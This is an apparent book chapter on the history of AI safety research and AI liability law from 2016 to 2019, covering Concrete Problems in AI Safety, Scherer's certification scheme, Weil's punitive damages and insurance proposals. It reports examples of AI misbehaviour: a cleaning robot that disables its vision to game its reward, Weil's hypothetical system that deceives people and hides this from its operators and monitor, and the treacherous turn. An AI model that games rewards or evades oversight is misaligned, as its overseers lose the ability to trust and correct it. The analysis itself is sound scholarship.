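Asaro preferred to rethink what the law means by agency and responsibility, though he admitted it was not yet clear how this would work. In the meantime, this would do little to help an injured person. He gave no evidence that strict liability would hold back innovation, and Vladeck had argued that a predictable rule might encourage it. Asaro's sentence on catastrophes is one of the few places where the grant programme's two subjects overlap, but he did not develop it. He and Wallach later edited a collection of papers on machine ethics that reprints the open letter and the research priorities, according to the contents list at Booktopia.

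### The cleaning robot

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had helped Open Philanthropy review the grant proposals. In June 2016 he and five colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published a paper that did much to fill the gap in safety research on modern machine learning. One of the colleagues, Paul Christiano, had a grant from the programme.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined an accident as unintended, harmful behaviour that may result from the "poor design" of an AI system in actual use. The definition excludes deliberate misuse, hacking, invasions of privacy and unfair decisions, which the paper listed as related problems. To a lawyer, an accident can happen even when the design is good, so a plaintiff like Mrs Arnold would have to prove the poor design that this definition assumes.

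"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. The robot learns by reinforcement, as many systems did at the time. It tries different actions, receives a numerical reward, and comes to prefer the actions that earn higher rewards.

| Problem | What goes wrong | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | It knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster |
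| Reward hacking | The system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose | Its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the true objective is too expensive to do often | It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but can't ask about every object |
| Safe exploration | The system tries something disastrous in order to learn | It experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket |
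| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in training | It uses harsh methods from a factory floor in an office |

Side effects and reward hacking come from a wrong objective. Exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even if the objective is right, because the system still has to learn and may learn from poor data.

The vase shows why a simple repair may fail. The designers could subtract points for breaking it, but an office contains countless other things to break. They might therefore penalise change in general. If *R* is the reward for cleaning, *s*₀ the state of the office at the start and *s* its state now, the robot could maximise

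*R* − *λ* · *d*(*s*, *s*₀),

where *d* measures the distance between the two states and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. This robot leaves the vase alone. Unfortunately it also has a reason to stop anyone else from changing the office, so if a worker moves a chair, it may put the chair back. A better baseline is the state the office would have reached if the robot had stood still. But standing still isn't always harmless, for example if the robot is carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designers describe a state: a spinning fan might count as constant or as always changing.

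Distributional shift is easier to quantify. Suppose that one training room in 1,000 contains a pet, that one office in ten does, and that the robot mishandles half the rooms with pets (for example, by washing the animal with soap) and 1% of the others. Its error rate is about 1% in training and nearly 6% in the offices. Engineers who know how common pets are in both places can predict this by weighting each training example *x* by *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), its probability in use divided by its probability in training. A room with a pet gets a weight of 0.1/0.001 = 100. With only 1,000 training rooms, however, about one would have a pet, so the prediction would depend almost entirely on that room. If none had a pet, the engineers would get no warning.

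### From superintelligence to machine learning

Amodei and colleagues cited Bostrom's book as an example of the extreme scenarios that had dominated public discussion. They thought such scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation and weren't necessary for a productive discussion of accidents. They noted that MIRI had studied some of the same problems more philosophically, but they wanted problems researchers could experiment on immediately. They mentioned in passing that people often called reducing accident risk "AI safety".

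This opened AI safety to researchers who held no view on superintelligence. A doctoral student could, for example, train a simulated robot to avoid vases and publish the results. The wording also brought the term closer to what engineers already meant by safety, since a robot that puts a wet mop in a socket is an electrical hazard, like a faulty kettle.

The older concern remained, however. Reward hacking is the problem that Wiener's bottle factory and Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner had illustrated, and the vase is a small example of what a paperclip maker would destroy through indifference. Amodei and colleagues wrote that their approach would probably be useful for both short-term and long-term risks. David Krueger, one of the researchers they thanked for comments, later argued that people had broadened the term "AI safety" partly to gain legitimacy.

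The older meaning remained in use alongside the new one. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark and describes its five problems, but defines the field by the long-term risks of AGI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) presents the same five problems as accident risks, then discusses a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that widened "safety" again to include monitoring and effects on whole social systems.

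"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says almost nothing about who should pay when a robot breaks a vase. Its short list of related topics includes an entry on policy, which cites Calo's 2011 article proposing limited immunity for some robot makers.

### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known objection of the period came from Andrew Ng, a leading deep learning researcher who was then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu. In March 2015 he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Mars might become overpopulated one day, but nobody had set foot there yet, so he saw no useful way to work on the problem.

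One of the two claims in his comparison is that dangerous AI was very far off. Russell and colleagues had already answered this by recalling that Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. This example shows only that experts can be wrong, and other experts have expected breakthroughs too soon. Their other argument was better. People insure their homes without expecting a fire, and a risk that is too large to ignore is likewise enough to justify a modest amount of research. But insurance pays out after a fire, whereas the research might turn out to be useless, which Open Philanthropy named as the main risk of its own grant.

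Ng's other claim was that nobody could do anything useful yet. Russell later replied that a closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe when they arrived. *Concrete Problems* gave a more practical reply by proposing experiments that people could run in 2016. One was to train a speech recogniser on a standard set of recordings and test whether it could predict its own errors on noisy or accented speech. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others trained simulated robots by having people choose the better of two short video clips, and AI companies later used the same method to train chatbots. This is good evidence that early safety research could be useful, although the method helped make AI more capable and profitable as well as easier to direct.

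It was harder to tell whether such work would help with a superintelligence. The five problems don't include Bostrom's treacherous turn, though they come close with the example of a robot that hides so that nobody can tell it about new messes.

Oren Etzioni, who ran a large AI institute in Seattle, complained that one-sided press coverage of the risks was damaging the field's reputation, but he still signed the open letter. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Amodei and colleagues cited among the critics of extreme scenarios, thought Bostrom had overstated how hard the control problem was. Davis suggested giving the machine a list of admirable dead people and telling it to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. He reasoned that a superintelligence would know what they thought from reading their biographies.

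These arguments date from when the best AI systems played board games and labelled photographs. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing a growing share of their research, so Ng's claim that the risk was distant has held up poorly. Davis was right that AI systems would learn a great deal about what people disapprove of, since chatbots can describe it in detail. But in 2026 developers still had no method that guaranteed a system would always act on that knowledge.

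## 2016: a proposal to tie safety certification to liability

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon, proposed a new American agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Anyone hurt by a certified system would have to prove negligence, while the companies behind an uncertified one would be strictly liable. Scherer considered both liability and superintelligence. Sotala and Yampolskiy's catalogue of responses to AGI had no entry for making developers pay for damage, and most lawyers who wrote about driverless cars ignored superintelligence. Several later bills resemble Scherer's scheme.

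Scherer thanked Daniel Dewey, a co-author of the 2015 research priorities, and Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI, for comments on drafts. He quoted Musk's call for oversight on the second page, and he cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Omohundro's paper on drives alongside Vladeck, Hubbard and Calo. The Future of Life Institute (2016) recommended the article to its readers in January, before the journal's spring issue. These details are good evidence that the two debates were connected by 2016, though they don't show that either grew out of the other.

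### Unforeseen behaviour

Scherer thought AI was harder to regulate than earlier dangerous technologies, partly because its designers often cannot foresee what it will do. One of his examples was C-Path, a program that analysed breast cancer samples. Its results showed that the supportive tissue around a tumour was a better guide to the patient's prospects than the cancer cells, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. Customers want such systems because they produce answers people would miss, so designers intend them to do unexpected things without intending any particular one.

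This creates a problem with superseding causes, which are events between a defendant's wrongful act and the injury that a court considers sufficient to relieve the defendant of liability. Suppose a warehouse robot keeps learning after it is sold. The workers always step aside for it, so it learns not to slow down near people, and then it hits a visitor who stands still. The maker could argue that the robot's experience in the warehouse, which no maker could have predicted, caused the accident. If the court agreed, and the warehouse had not been careless either, the visitor would have nobody to hold liable.

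A court might answer that a company selling a learning machine should expect it to learn some harmful behavior. Scherer's proposed law leaves this question to the courts. Strict liability would not clearly settle it, because a plaintiff who no longer had to prove carelessness would still have to show that the defendant was legally responsible for causing the harm.

### Losing control

Scherer distinguished two ways of losing control of an AI system. A loss of local control means that the people legally responsible for the system can no longer control it, for example because someone has hacked it. A loss of general control means that nobody can control it. He thought even a loss of general control might do little harm if the system's objectives matched the public's, but he doubted that anyone could reliably make them match, since people cannot define their own values precisely. For this argument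 he relied on Bostrom, Muehlhauser and MIRI, and he repeated the example of a machine that ends human suffering by ending the human race.

He did not ask readers to accept such scenarios. Trading programs already bought and sold shares too fast for people to intervene, and in the "flash crash" of 2010 they had disrupted the stock market within minutes. People could, at least in theory, reverse those trades. But he wrote that if systems able to escape all human control proved a real possibility, it would be necessary to act before they caused harm. His main proposal, however, relies heavily on damages, which are paid after harm occurs.

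### Discreet, diffuse, discrete and opaque

Four features of AI development would also make it hard to regulate in advance:

- **Discreet.** Developers need little visible infrastructure, unlike the builders of a nuclear plant.
- **Diffuse.** People far apart can work on the same component. On one day in April 2015, nine people made 19 changes to scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code. Those who gave a location were in Switzerland, France, the United States and India.
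- **Discrete.** Different groups can build the components at different times without knowing how anyone will combine them.
- **Opaque.** Companies can keep the workings secret, and outsiders may be unable to reconstruct them. A car has about 30,000 parts, but mechanics understand how they fit together.

The same features make it hard to compensate people after an injury. An injured person may have to choose among dozens of possible defendants, some of whom wrote their code years before anyone thought of the product.

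McGinnis had used the image of a researcher in a garage to argue against restrictions. Scherer agreed that anybody with a computer could contribute to AI, but he expected the most important advances to come from large companies that regulators could easily find. He cited Google's $500 million purchase of DeepMind and the cost of computing power. He was largely right, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments of the most advanced AI.

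### Legislatures, agencies and courts

Scherer told an audience at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta that before industrialisation, people managed risks mostly by resolving individual disputes. Factories and mass-produced goods then put many people in danger at once, and governments set up specialised agencies. In his article, Scherer considers which part of government should do which job in regulating AI.

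| Institution | What it does well | What it does badly | Its job in Scherer's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Decides questions of value, such as how much risk is acceptable, because voters elect its members | Lacks expertise, and often depends on lobbyists and brief hearings | Set the law's purposes and approve the definition of AI |
| Agency | Hires specialists, investigates independently and can act before harm occurs | Makes rules slowly, and may have experts on the wrong generation of AI | Write safety standards and certify systems |
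| Court | Establishes what happened in one accident and divides responsibility | Waits for harm, and sees little of a technology's overall benefits | Decide claims for damages |

Scherer doubted that courts could judge a technology as a whole. If a financial program makes one terrible investment but leaves most of its users richer, only the users who lost money will sue. Each side also chooses its own experts, and a jury may not be able to tell which represent mainstream scientific opinion. He thought an agency with many specialists would be harder to mislead.

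He also acknowledged the weaknesses of agencies. When a technology is new, the few people who understand it can earn more in industry, and a rule may take effect only after the product has caused harm or become obsolete. These are serious objections to the agency he went on to propose, and he answered them only in part, by letting it change its testing rules quickly and requiring it to review its definition of AI from time to time.

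### The Artificial Intelligence Development Act

Scherer called his proposed law the Artificial Intelligence Development Act. Its opening clause would set out the aims of making AI safe and secure, keeping it under human control and aligning it with people's interests. Muehlhauser and Bostrom had long asked for most of this.

He left the definition of AI to the agency, but the legislature would have to ratify it because it would determine the reach of the agency's power. He thought that a definition based on pursuing goals might include a machine that stamps metal, and that one based on acting rationally would cover harmless chess programs and miss dangerous systems that behave erratically.

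Certification would work like this:

1. The developer tests the system in a closed environment. The agency's rules might forbid connecting it to a network, giving it a robot arm or a 3-D printer, or using more than a set amount of computing power. Tests that follow the rules are exempt from strict liability.
2. The developer submits the complete source code, a description of the hardware and software used in testing, the results, and anything else relevant to safety.
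3. The agency's staff run tests of their own. They compare the system with published standards on matters such as physical danger, goal alignment and human control.
4. If the system passes, the agency certifies it, perhaps only for certain settings or with certain safety procedures. New versions and new uses can go through a faster process.

Scherer proposed "limited liability" for the makers and sellers of a certified system, meaning that a victim would have to prove negligence. He did not propose a cap on damages. If every company involved was insolvent, a victim who won in court could claim the unpaid amount from a fund run by the agency. After each successful suit over the design of a certified system, the agency would publish a report like those on plane crashes.

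Companies could still sell uncertified systems, but they would be strictly liable for any harm, jointly and severally with everyone else who had developed, distributed, sold or operated the system. Vladeck had suggested something similar for driverless cars under the name "common enterprise". Scherer avoided that name because the people who write an AI system's components may have no connection with one another. If somebody had modified a certified system, a judge would identify the point at which it stopped matching the certified version, and only companies before that point would keep their protection.

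Step 3 would have been the hardest to carry out. In 2016 nobody had a reliable test for goal alignment, and Bostrom had warned that a dangerous machine might behave well during testing. Source code would not have helped much with a neural network, whose behaviour depends mostly on millions of numbers set during training. The agency could have demanded those numbers too, but its staff would not have known how to interpret them.

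### What a certificate is worth

Some invented numbers show how the two kinds of liability would affect a company. Suppose it has $200 million in assets and sells software that manages electricity networks. Without certification, the software has a 10% chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people $20 million. Under strict liability the company can expect to pay

0.10 × $20 million = $2 million a year.

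Suppose that preparing for certification leads its engineers to a fault, and that fixing it lowers the chance of an accident to 6%. Suppose also that victims of a certified system manage to prove negligence three times in ten. The company can then expect to pay

0.06 × 0.3 × $20 million = $360,000 a year.

The company will apply for certification if the fix, the tests and the paperwork cost less than the $1.64 million a year it saves. The public is safer, since the expected harm falls from $2 million to $1.2 million. But victims now bear $840,000 of that harm, whereas under strict liability they would have borne none. Scherer wrote that his scheme would ensure compensation for victims, but people harmed by certified systems would be compensated only if they could prove that someone was careless.

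Now suppose the uncertified software causes a $20 million accident after its maker has gone bankrupt with nothing left. A court holds the maker 60% responsible, a sensor company 10% and the network's operator 30%. If each paid only its own share, the victims would get $8 million. Under joint and several liability, they can collect all $20 million from the operator. The operator can recover $2 million from the sensor company, but it may still have to pay $18 million for an accident that was mostly someone else's fault. This is harsh, but it gives operators a strong reason to examine software before they buy it, as Scherer wanted.

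If the software was certified and only its bankrupt maker was negligent, the victims might get nothing. The operator and the sensor company owe nothing because they took reasonable care. The fund, as Scherer described it, would pay only if all the companies involved were insolvent, and these two are not. He may not have intended this gap, and a legislature could easily close it.

### A harm a hundred times larger than the company

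Suppose the same software also has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a collapse that costs $20 billion, a hundred times the company's assets. The expected harm is $20 million a year. But if *p* is the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss and *A* everything the company owns, the company can expect to lose only

*p* × min(*L*, *A*) = 0.001 × $200 million = $200,000 a year.

A precaution that cost $1 million a year and halved the risk would spare the public $10 million but save the company only $100,000, so a company concerned only with its own losses would not take it. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment-proof". The problem, which Shavell had analysed in the 1980s, can arise without a catastrophe. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes it among start-ups that sell legal advice from AI, some of which could not pay for much smaller mistakes.

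Scherer's scheme does little to change this. Avoiding strict liability for this risk is worth at most $200,000 a year to the company. The incentive to seek certification is therefore weakest, relative to the harm, for the most dangerous systems. Joint and several liability helps somewhat. If the other companies involved owned $1.8 billion between them, the victims could recover $2 billion, a tenth of their loss. If the system was certified, Congress could put enough money into the fund to pay for the rest, but this would not make the company more careful. Liability could not be enforced after a disaster that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to sue.

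The agency's tests are a better safeguard because they happen first. But if the agency concluded that a system might cause a catastrophe, it could only refuse certification. The company could then sell the system anyway and accept strict liability, which in this example would cost the company very little.

Scherer acknowledged that damages might be ineffective against catastrophic risks, and he offered the Act as the start of a conversation. He mentioned, as one alternative, an approval process like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps a drug off the market until it has passed several phases of testing. He had rejected this for his main proposal because he feared it would stifle innovation, but he wrote that it might be necessary if AI "truly poses a catastrophic risk". FDA-style approval could keep the network software off the market, but it would not necessarily prevent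 an accident in the developer's own laboratory.

His other main alternative was to require makers and operators to buy insurance, with premiums that reflected the danger. He also mentioned requiring code to be published, and combining McGinnis's research grants with strict treatment of developers who ignored the findings. Like Vladeck, he mentioned legal personhood for AI systems. The law might set the systems a "minimum wage" high enough to cover the harm they were likely to cause, so that they could pay damages.

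### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has tried hardest to adapt legal damages to catastrophes. His *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) proposed that courts charge developers for catastrophic risks when a smaller accident reveals them. In his example, an AI system cannot find enough volunteers for a trial of a risky drug, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its operators and from another AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm.

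Ordinary damages would come to $10 million. But suppose the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so Weil would award each participant another $20 million in punitive damages.

This example assumes that a revealing accident will happen first, but a developer deciding whether to deploy the system does not know that. If the chance of one is 10%, a $2 billion award has an expected cost of only $200 million. To make the developer bear the whole risk, the award would have to be $20 billion, which is about the most commercial insurance any company can buy, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025). Many developers could not pay it, and the original difficulty would return.

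Weil recognised several other obstacles. American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are many times the ordinary damages. Here the ratio would be 200 to 1. Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Weil replied that regulators have to make similar estimates before anyone has seen the system fail. This is a fair point, but the size of his award depends on the estimate. If the jury put the risk at 0.02%, the damages would fall to $200 million. An agency, by contrast, only has to judge whether the risk is too high to allow the system.

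Weil also wanted strict liability for ordinary harm. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compared AI developers to people who use dynamite or keep tigers, who are already strictly liable. He argued that negligence liability gives companies a reason only to adopt established precautions, while strict liability also gives them a reason to find new ones. Scherer's proposal has this problem because certified companies would be liable only for negligence. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of an accident further, from 6% to 4%, would spare the public $400,000 a year, but it would save the company only $120,000 if victims still proved negligence three times in ten.

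In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Mark Geistfeld, an expert on accident law, objects to strict liability on the grounds that many victims already have health insurance. If companies must insure against the same injuries, customers pay for the second policy through higher prices. Strict liability would leave them worse off unless it prevented enough accidents to outweigh this cost. The objection is strongest for common accidents and much weaker for catastrophes, where the problem is a lack of insurance.

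Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) reports that by February of that year Weil was presenting his proposal as a package of strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he has conceded that liability cannot solve the shortage of safety research, because a company that pays for such research shares the benefits with its competitors.

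### Capping what certified companies pay

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) proposed a scheme close to Scherer's but did not cite him. A federal body would certify developers that documented their safety work thoroughly, and the law would cap those developers' liability. The model was the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the liability of American nuclear plants.

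A liability cap goes further than anything Scherer proposed for certified companies, because it would protect even a negligent one. If the example company's liability were capped at $100 million, its expected loss from the $20 billion disaster would fall from $200,000 a year to at most $100,000. Weil opposed the nuclear model because a cap weakens the incentive to prevent disasters. He argued that regulators can make up for this with nuclear plants, since engineers know how to make them safe, but that nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. Kierans and colleagues accepted that a cap does not reduce the danger, and that damages cannot prevent every harm.

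They wanted developers to document risks throughout training, because a system might escape or help build its successors inside the company before any customer used it. Scherer's Act largely leaves out this stage, since it deals mainly with systems for commercial sale or use and would exempt approved testing from strict liability.

Kierans and colleagues also argued that courts could act without a new agency. In 1932, a court held that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care by not providing a working radio receiver. Tugs commonly lacked one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. A voluntary American framework for managing AI risks advises developers to have a plan for halting an unacceptably dangerous system. Kierans and colleagues thought a court might find a company negligent for lacking such a plan, even if most companies had none. That would help after a moderate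 accident, but it would not solve the problem of companies that cannot pay the damages they owe.

### Insurers as regulators

Scherer devoted only one sentence to compulsory insurance, but it has since become the most debated of his alternatives. Its supporters hope that insurers, who would have to pay for accidents, will inspect AI companies and charge the dangerous ones more.

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubted this because of the record of cyber insurance. Insurers had little data, relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details, and set most premiums by a customer's revenue or industry, so customers gained little by improving their security. Surprised by a surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020, insurers doubled or tripled many premiums. After an attack, the lawyers they supplied sometimes kept the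 findings secret in case someone sued. Schwarcz and Wolff feared that AI insurers would likewise help companies avoid lawsuits without making their systems safer, and they preferred laws that require companies to report risks and incidents.

Cristian Trout, who works for a company that helps price insurance for AI and so has a commercial interest in the question, was more hopeful in a reply, *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026). Trout noted that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, and that experts can deliberately attack a working AI system to test it far more cheaply than they could stress-test a nuclear plant. Insurers have also coped with rare disasters before. By the 1970s nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report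 of the time had put it at one in 20,000.

Trout's earlier article also qualifies the example of the $200 million company. In 2025 Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and could have paid $20 billion. Many start-ups could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have needed more money from investors to do so. For a company with net assets of $300 billion, a harm a hundred times larger would cost $30 trillion, about a year's output of the American economy.

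Trout concluded, with some surprise, that the race for customers, the temptation to leave safety research to competitors, and overconfident founders seemed to matter more than companies' inability to pay damages. Trout guessed that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition, but it counts against any scheme that relies mainly on the fear of damages, including Scherer's.

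Trout recommended compulsory insurance for catastrophes only, preferably through a mutual insurer that the AI companies would own together. Each company would then lose money if another was reckless, and the mutual could pay for research that benefits all of them. Companies could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through subsidiaries.

In July 2026 Trout and colleagues, including Weil and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and several insurers, estimated that businesses could buy billions of dollars of insurance cover for AI agents by 2030 if the industry worked together. They thought engineered pandemics, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI would need other arrangements. These might include a mutual insurer, special liability laws, government guarantees, and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

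None of these arrangements could compensate anyone for human extinction. Trout hoped that precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make extinction less likely, if the two have similar causes. Weil's punitive damages depend on a dangerous system causing a smaller accident first. He thought this likely enough to rely on, but admitted that his scheme would work poorly without such warnings, which a machine that made Bostrom's treacherous turn would not give.

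## 2016–2019: the first hearings, reports and bills in the United States and Britain

On 12 October 2016 the White House and a committee of the House of Commons each published a report on AI. Both cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper released less than four months earlier. Officials and politicians thus took up AI safety soon after machine-learning researchers had redefined the term, and they mostly used it in its newer sense of preventing accidents.

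### Five workshops and 161 replies

The White House held five public workshops between May and July 2016, on law, social good, emerging topics, safety and control, and the economy. More than 2,000 people attended, according to the resulting report, the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

The workshop on safety took place in Pittsburgh on 28 June. Its announcement, Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), said many technical leaders now thought confidence in safety was the main limit on using AI, and gave the example of a driverless car passing through roadworks on a rainy night. Carnegie Mellon's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists the speakers over two days, who included Dario Amodei, Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, and Drew Bagnell of Uber, which was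 about to offer rides in self-driving cars in Pittsburgh.

Andrew Moore, the university's dean of computer science, argued that engineers could not see inside modern AI systems well enough to predict their failures. He said the best they could do was list many bad outcomes and write a test for each. This method depends on somebody thinking of the bad outcome first. The council described a photo-captioning program that did well in general tests but then labelled some dark-skinned people as gorillas, an error nobody had tested for. Moore also worried that a single accident might turn the public against AI and halt research that would save many lives.

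The White House also asked for written comments and received 161. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduces parts of about a dozen, chosen because they deal with safety or the long term, so they are not a representative sample. Bostrom suggested four research topics, including how to build a system that does not resist being interrupted. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding, since AI "operates within the parameters that humans permit". Wiener's checkers program was already a counterexample to the idea that machines do only what people foresee.

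In its reply, the AAAI, the AI researchers' society, called for a discipline of "AI Safety Engineering", Yampolskiy's phrase from 2011, but added that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence. It compared loss of control over AI with loss of control over any other autonomous system, and suggested that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings. The National Science and Technology Council then recommended that AI and safety professionals work towards "a mature field of AI safety engineering", borrowing methods from the builders of aircraft, bridges and power plants. Whether the government had adopted Yampolskiy's phrase or reinvented it, its meaning was much closer to engineers' traditional idea of safety than to the guarantee he had wanted against machines cleverer than people.

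### "Little impact on current policy"

The council discussed superintelligence. It summarised the argument for an intelligence explosion and accepted that, in the worst case, humans might become extinct, but it concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

On timing, the council agreed with what it took to be the industry consensus, that general AI was at least decades away, and its covering letter called human-level AI very unlikely within 20 years. The council also cited a survey in which half the AI researchers gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2040, only 24 years after 2016. Researchers had told the White House that general AI might be approaching if one system could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks, if one method replaced many specialised ones, or if learning transferred from one problem to another. By 2026 large language models had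 gone a long way towards all three, so the council was probably too confident.

The council's other reason was that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" whether or not the fears were justified. Those policies were to deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and to fund some longer-term research. This reasoning works for research grants, which are cheap and useful either way, but less well for the FDA-style approval process that Scherer had mentioned for catastrophic risks. Such a process would be an expensive mistake if dangerous AI is a century away, but possibly essential if it is ten years away. The council also assumed that the government would have time to change course, which is one reason it recommended watching for milestones. In an interview that month, President Obama likewise saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks of general intelligence.

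MIRI called the White House report very promising. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard criticized it in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016). He objected to the report's comparison of AI's promise with that of mobile computing, and suspected that the officials knew better but did not want to alarm the public.

The council's approach to regulation started from the rules that already covered a product. It said officials should ask which risks AI would increase, which it would reduce, and whether existing rules were adequate. Most people who sent comments opposed broad regulation of AI research or practice. The council also wanted agencies to hire more technical experts, as Calo had urged in 2014. None of its 23 recommendations concerned who should pay for harm, and the Obama administration had only three months left to act on them.

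### Members of Parliament hear from Oxford

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began its inquiry in March 2016, after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee received 67 written submissions and questioned 12 witnesses, according to its report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). Members also visited DeepMind.

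Nicola Blackwood, chair of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, opened the first hearing by quoting Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". Nick Jennings, a computer scientist representing the Royal Society, answered that general AI was an extremely long way off. Later, a member asked whether programmers could build in something like Asimov's laws. The head of the research councils referred him to the British principles of robotics without listing them (*Oral evidence*, 2016).

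The second panel included Owen Cotton-Barratt of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. He told the committee that the average expert put even odds on human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, with perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s. He thought it too early for definitive answers and did not ask for a law on human-level AI, but he advised legislators to write rules that would still work if AI became far more capable, because early arrangements tend to last.

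Blackwood asked whether it was too early even for research on verifying such systems. Cotton-Barratt replied that it would be for most technologies, since research gets easier once there is something to study, but he made an exception for AI because its effects might be so large. His reply was more careful than most answers to Andrew Ng's joke about Mars because it granted that early research is inefficient.

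The committee quoted him on making AI decisions transparent, on privacy in medicine and on Britain's lead in studying these questions, but its conclusions left out his forecast and his advice about durable rules. Four institutes concerned with long-term risk, including his own and the Future of Life Institute, had jointly proposed a commission like Mary Warnock's, which examined fertility treatment in the 1980s. The committee recommended a standing commission on AI, though Nesta, a British innovation foundation, had also proposed something similar. The commission would set out principles and advise on any regulation needed to place "limits to its progression". That remit could include superintelligence, but the committee listed the pressing issues as verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety.

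The Oxford Martin School (2016), which housed Bostrom's institute, publicised its researchers' part in the inquiry. Their concerns differed. Michael Osborne, who had spoken on the economy in Puerto Rico, appeared at the second hearing (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016). He told members that researchers had put performance ahead of understanding their algorithms.

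The committee wanted to base the commission at the Alan Turing Institute. The institute wrote to the committee about the idea on 21 October 2016, and the government replied to the report in January 2017, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. No standing commission of that kind followed, but in 2018 the government set up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which could advise but not regulate.

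### A British answer for Mrs Arnold

The Commons committee treated liability as an open question and recommended no rule of its own. The Law Society, which represents solicitors in England and Wales, warned that leaving the question to the courts meant waiting for accidents, at great expense and distress to the people in them. The committee also reported the government's proposal to extend compulsory motor insurance to cover times when a car was driving itself.

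Parliament passed a revised version in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim and can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Someone in Mrs Arnold's position would no longer need an engineer to show that a better design was feasible. The insurer might need one, but it could afford to hire one. Her own carelessness would still reduce her damages. The RoboLaw researchers had suggested roughly this scheme in 2014.

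The solution depends on compulsory insurance, registered owners and accidents of limited size, which cars have and most AI does not. In April 2018, a House of Lords committee recommended that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, examine whether existing law adequately covered harm from AI in general.

### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a successor to its Puerto Rico conference at Asilomar in California, the site of the biologists' conference of 1975. More than 100 attendees worked through a long list of proposed principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers later signed them, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, and Amodei.

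Four of the principles bear most directly on safety and liability:

- **Safety.** AI systems should be safe and secure throughout their working lives, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible".
- **Failure transparency.** If a system causes harm, "it should be possible to ascertain why".
- **Responsibility.** Designers and builders are "stakeholders in the moral implications" of how people use and misuse their systems.
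- **Risks.** Catastrophic and existential risks must be subject to planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact".

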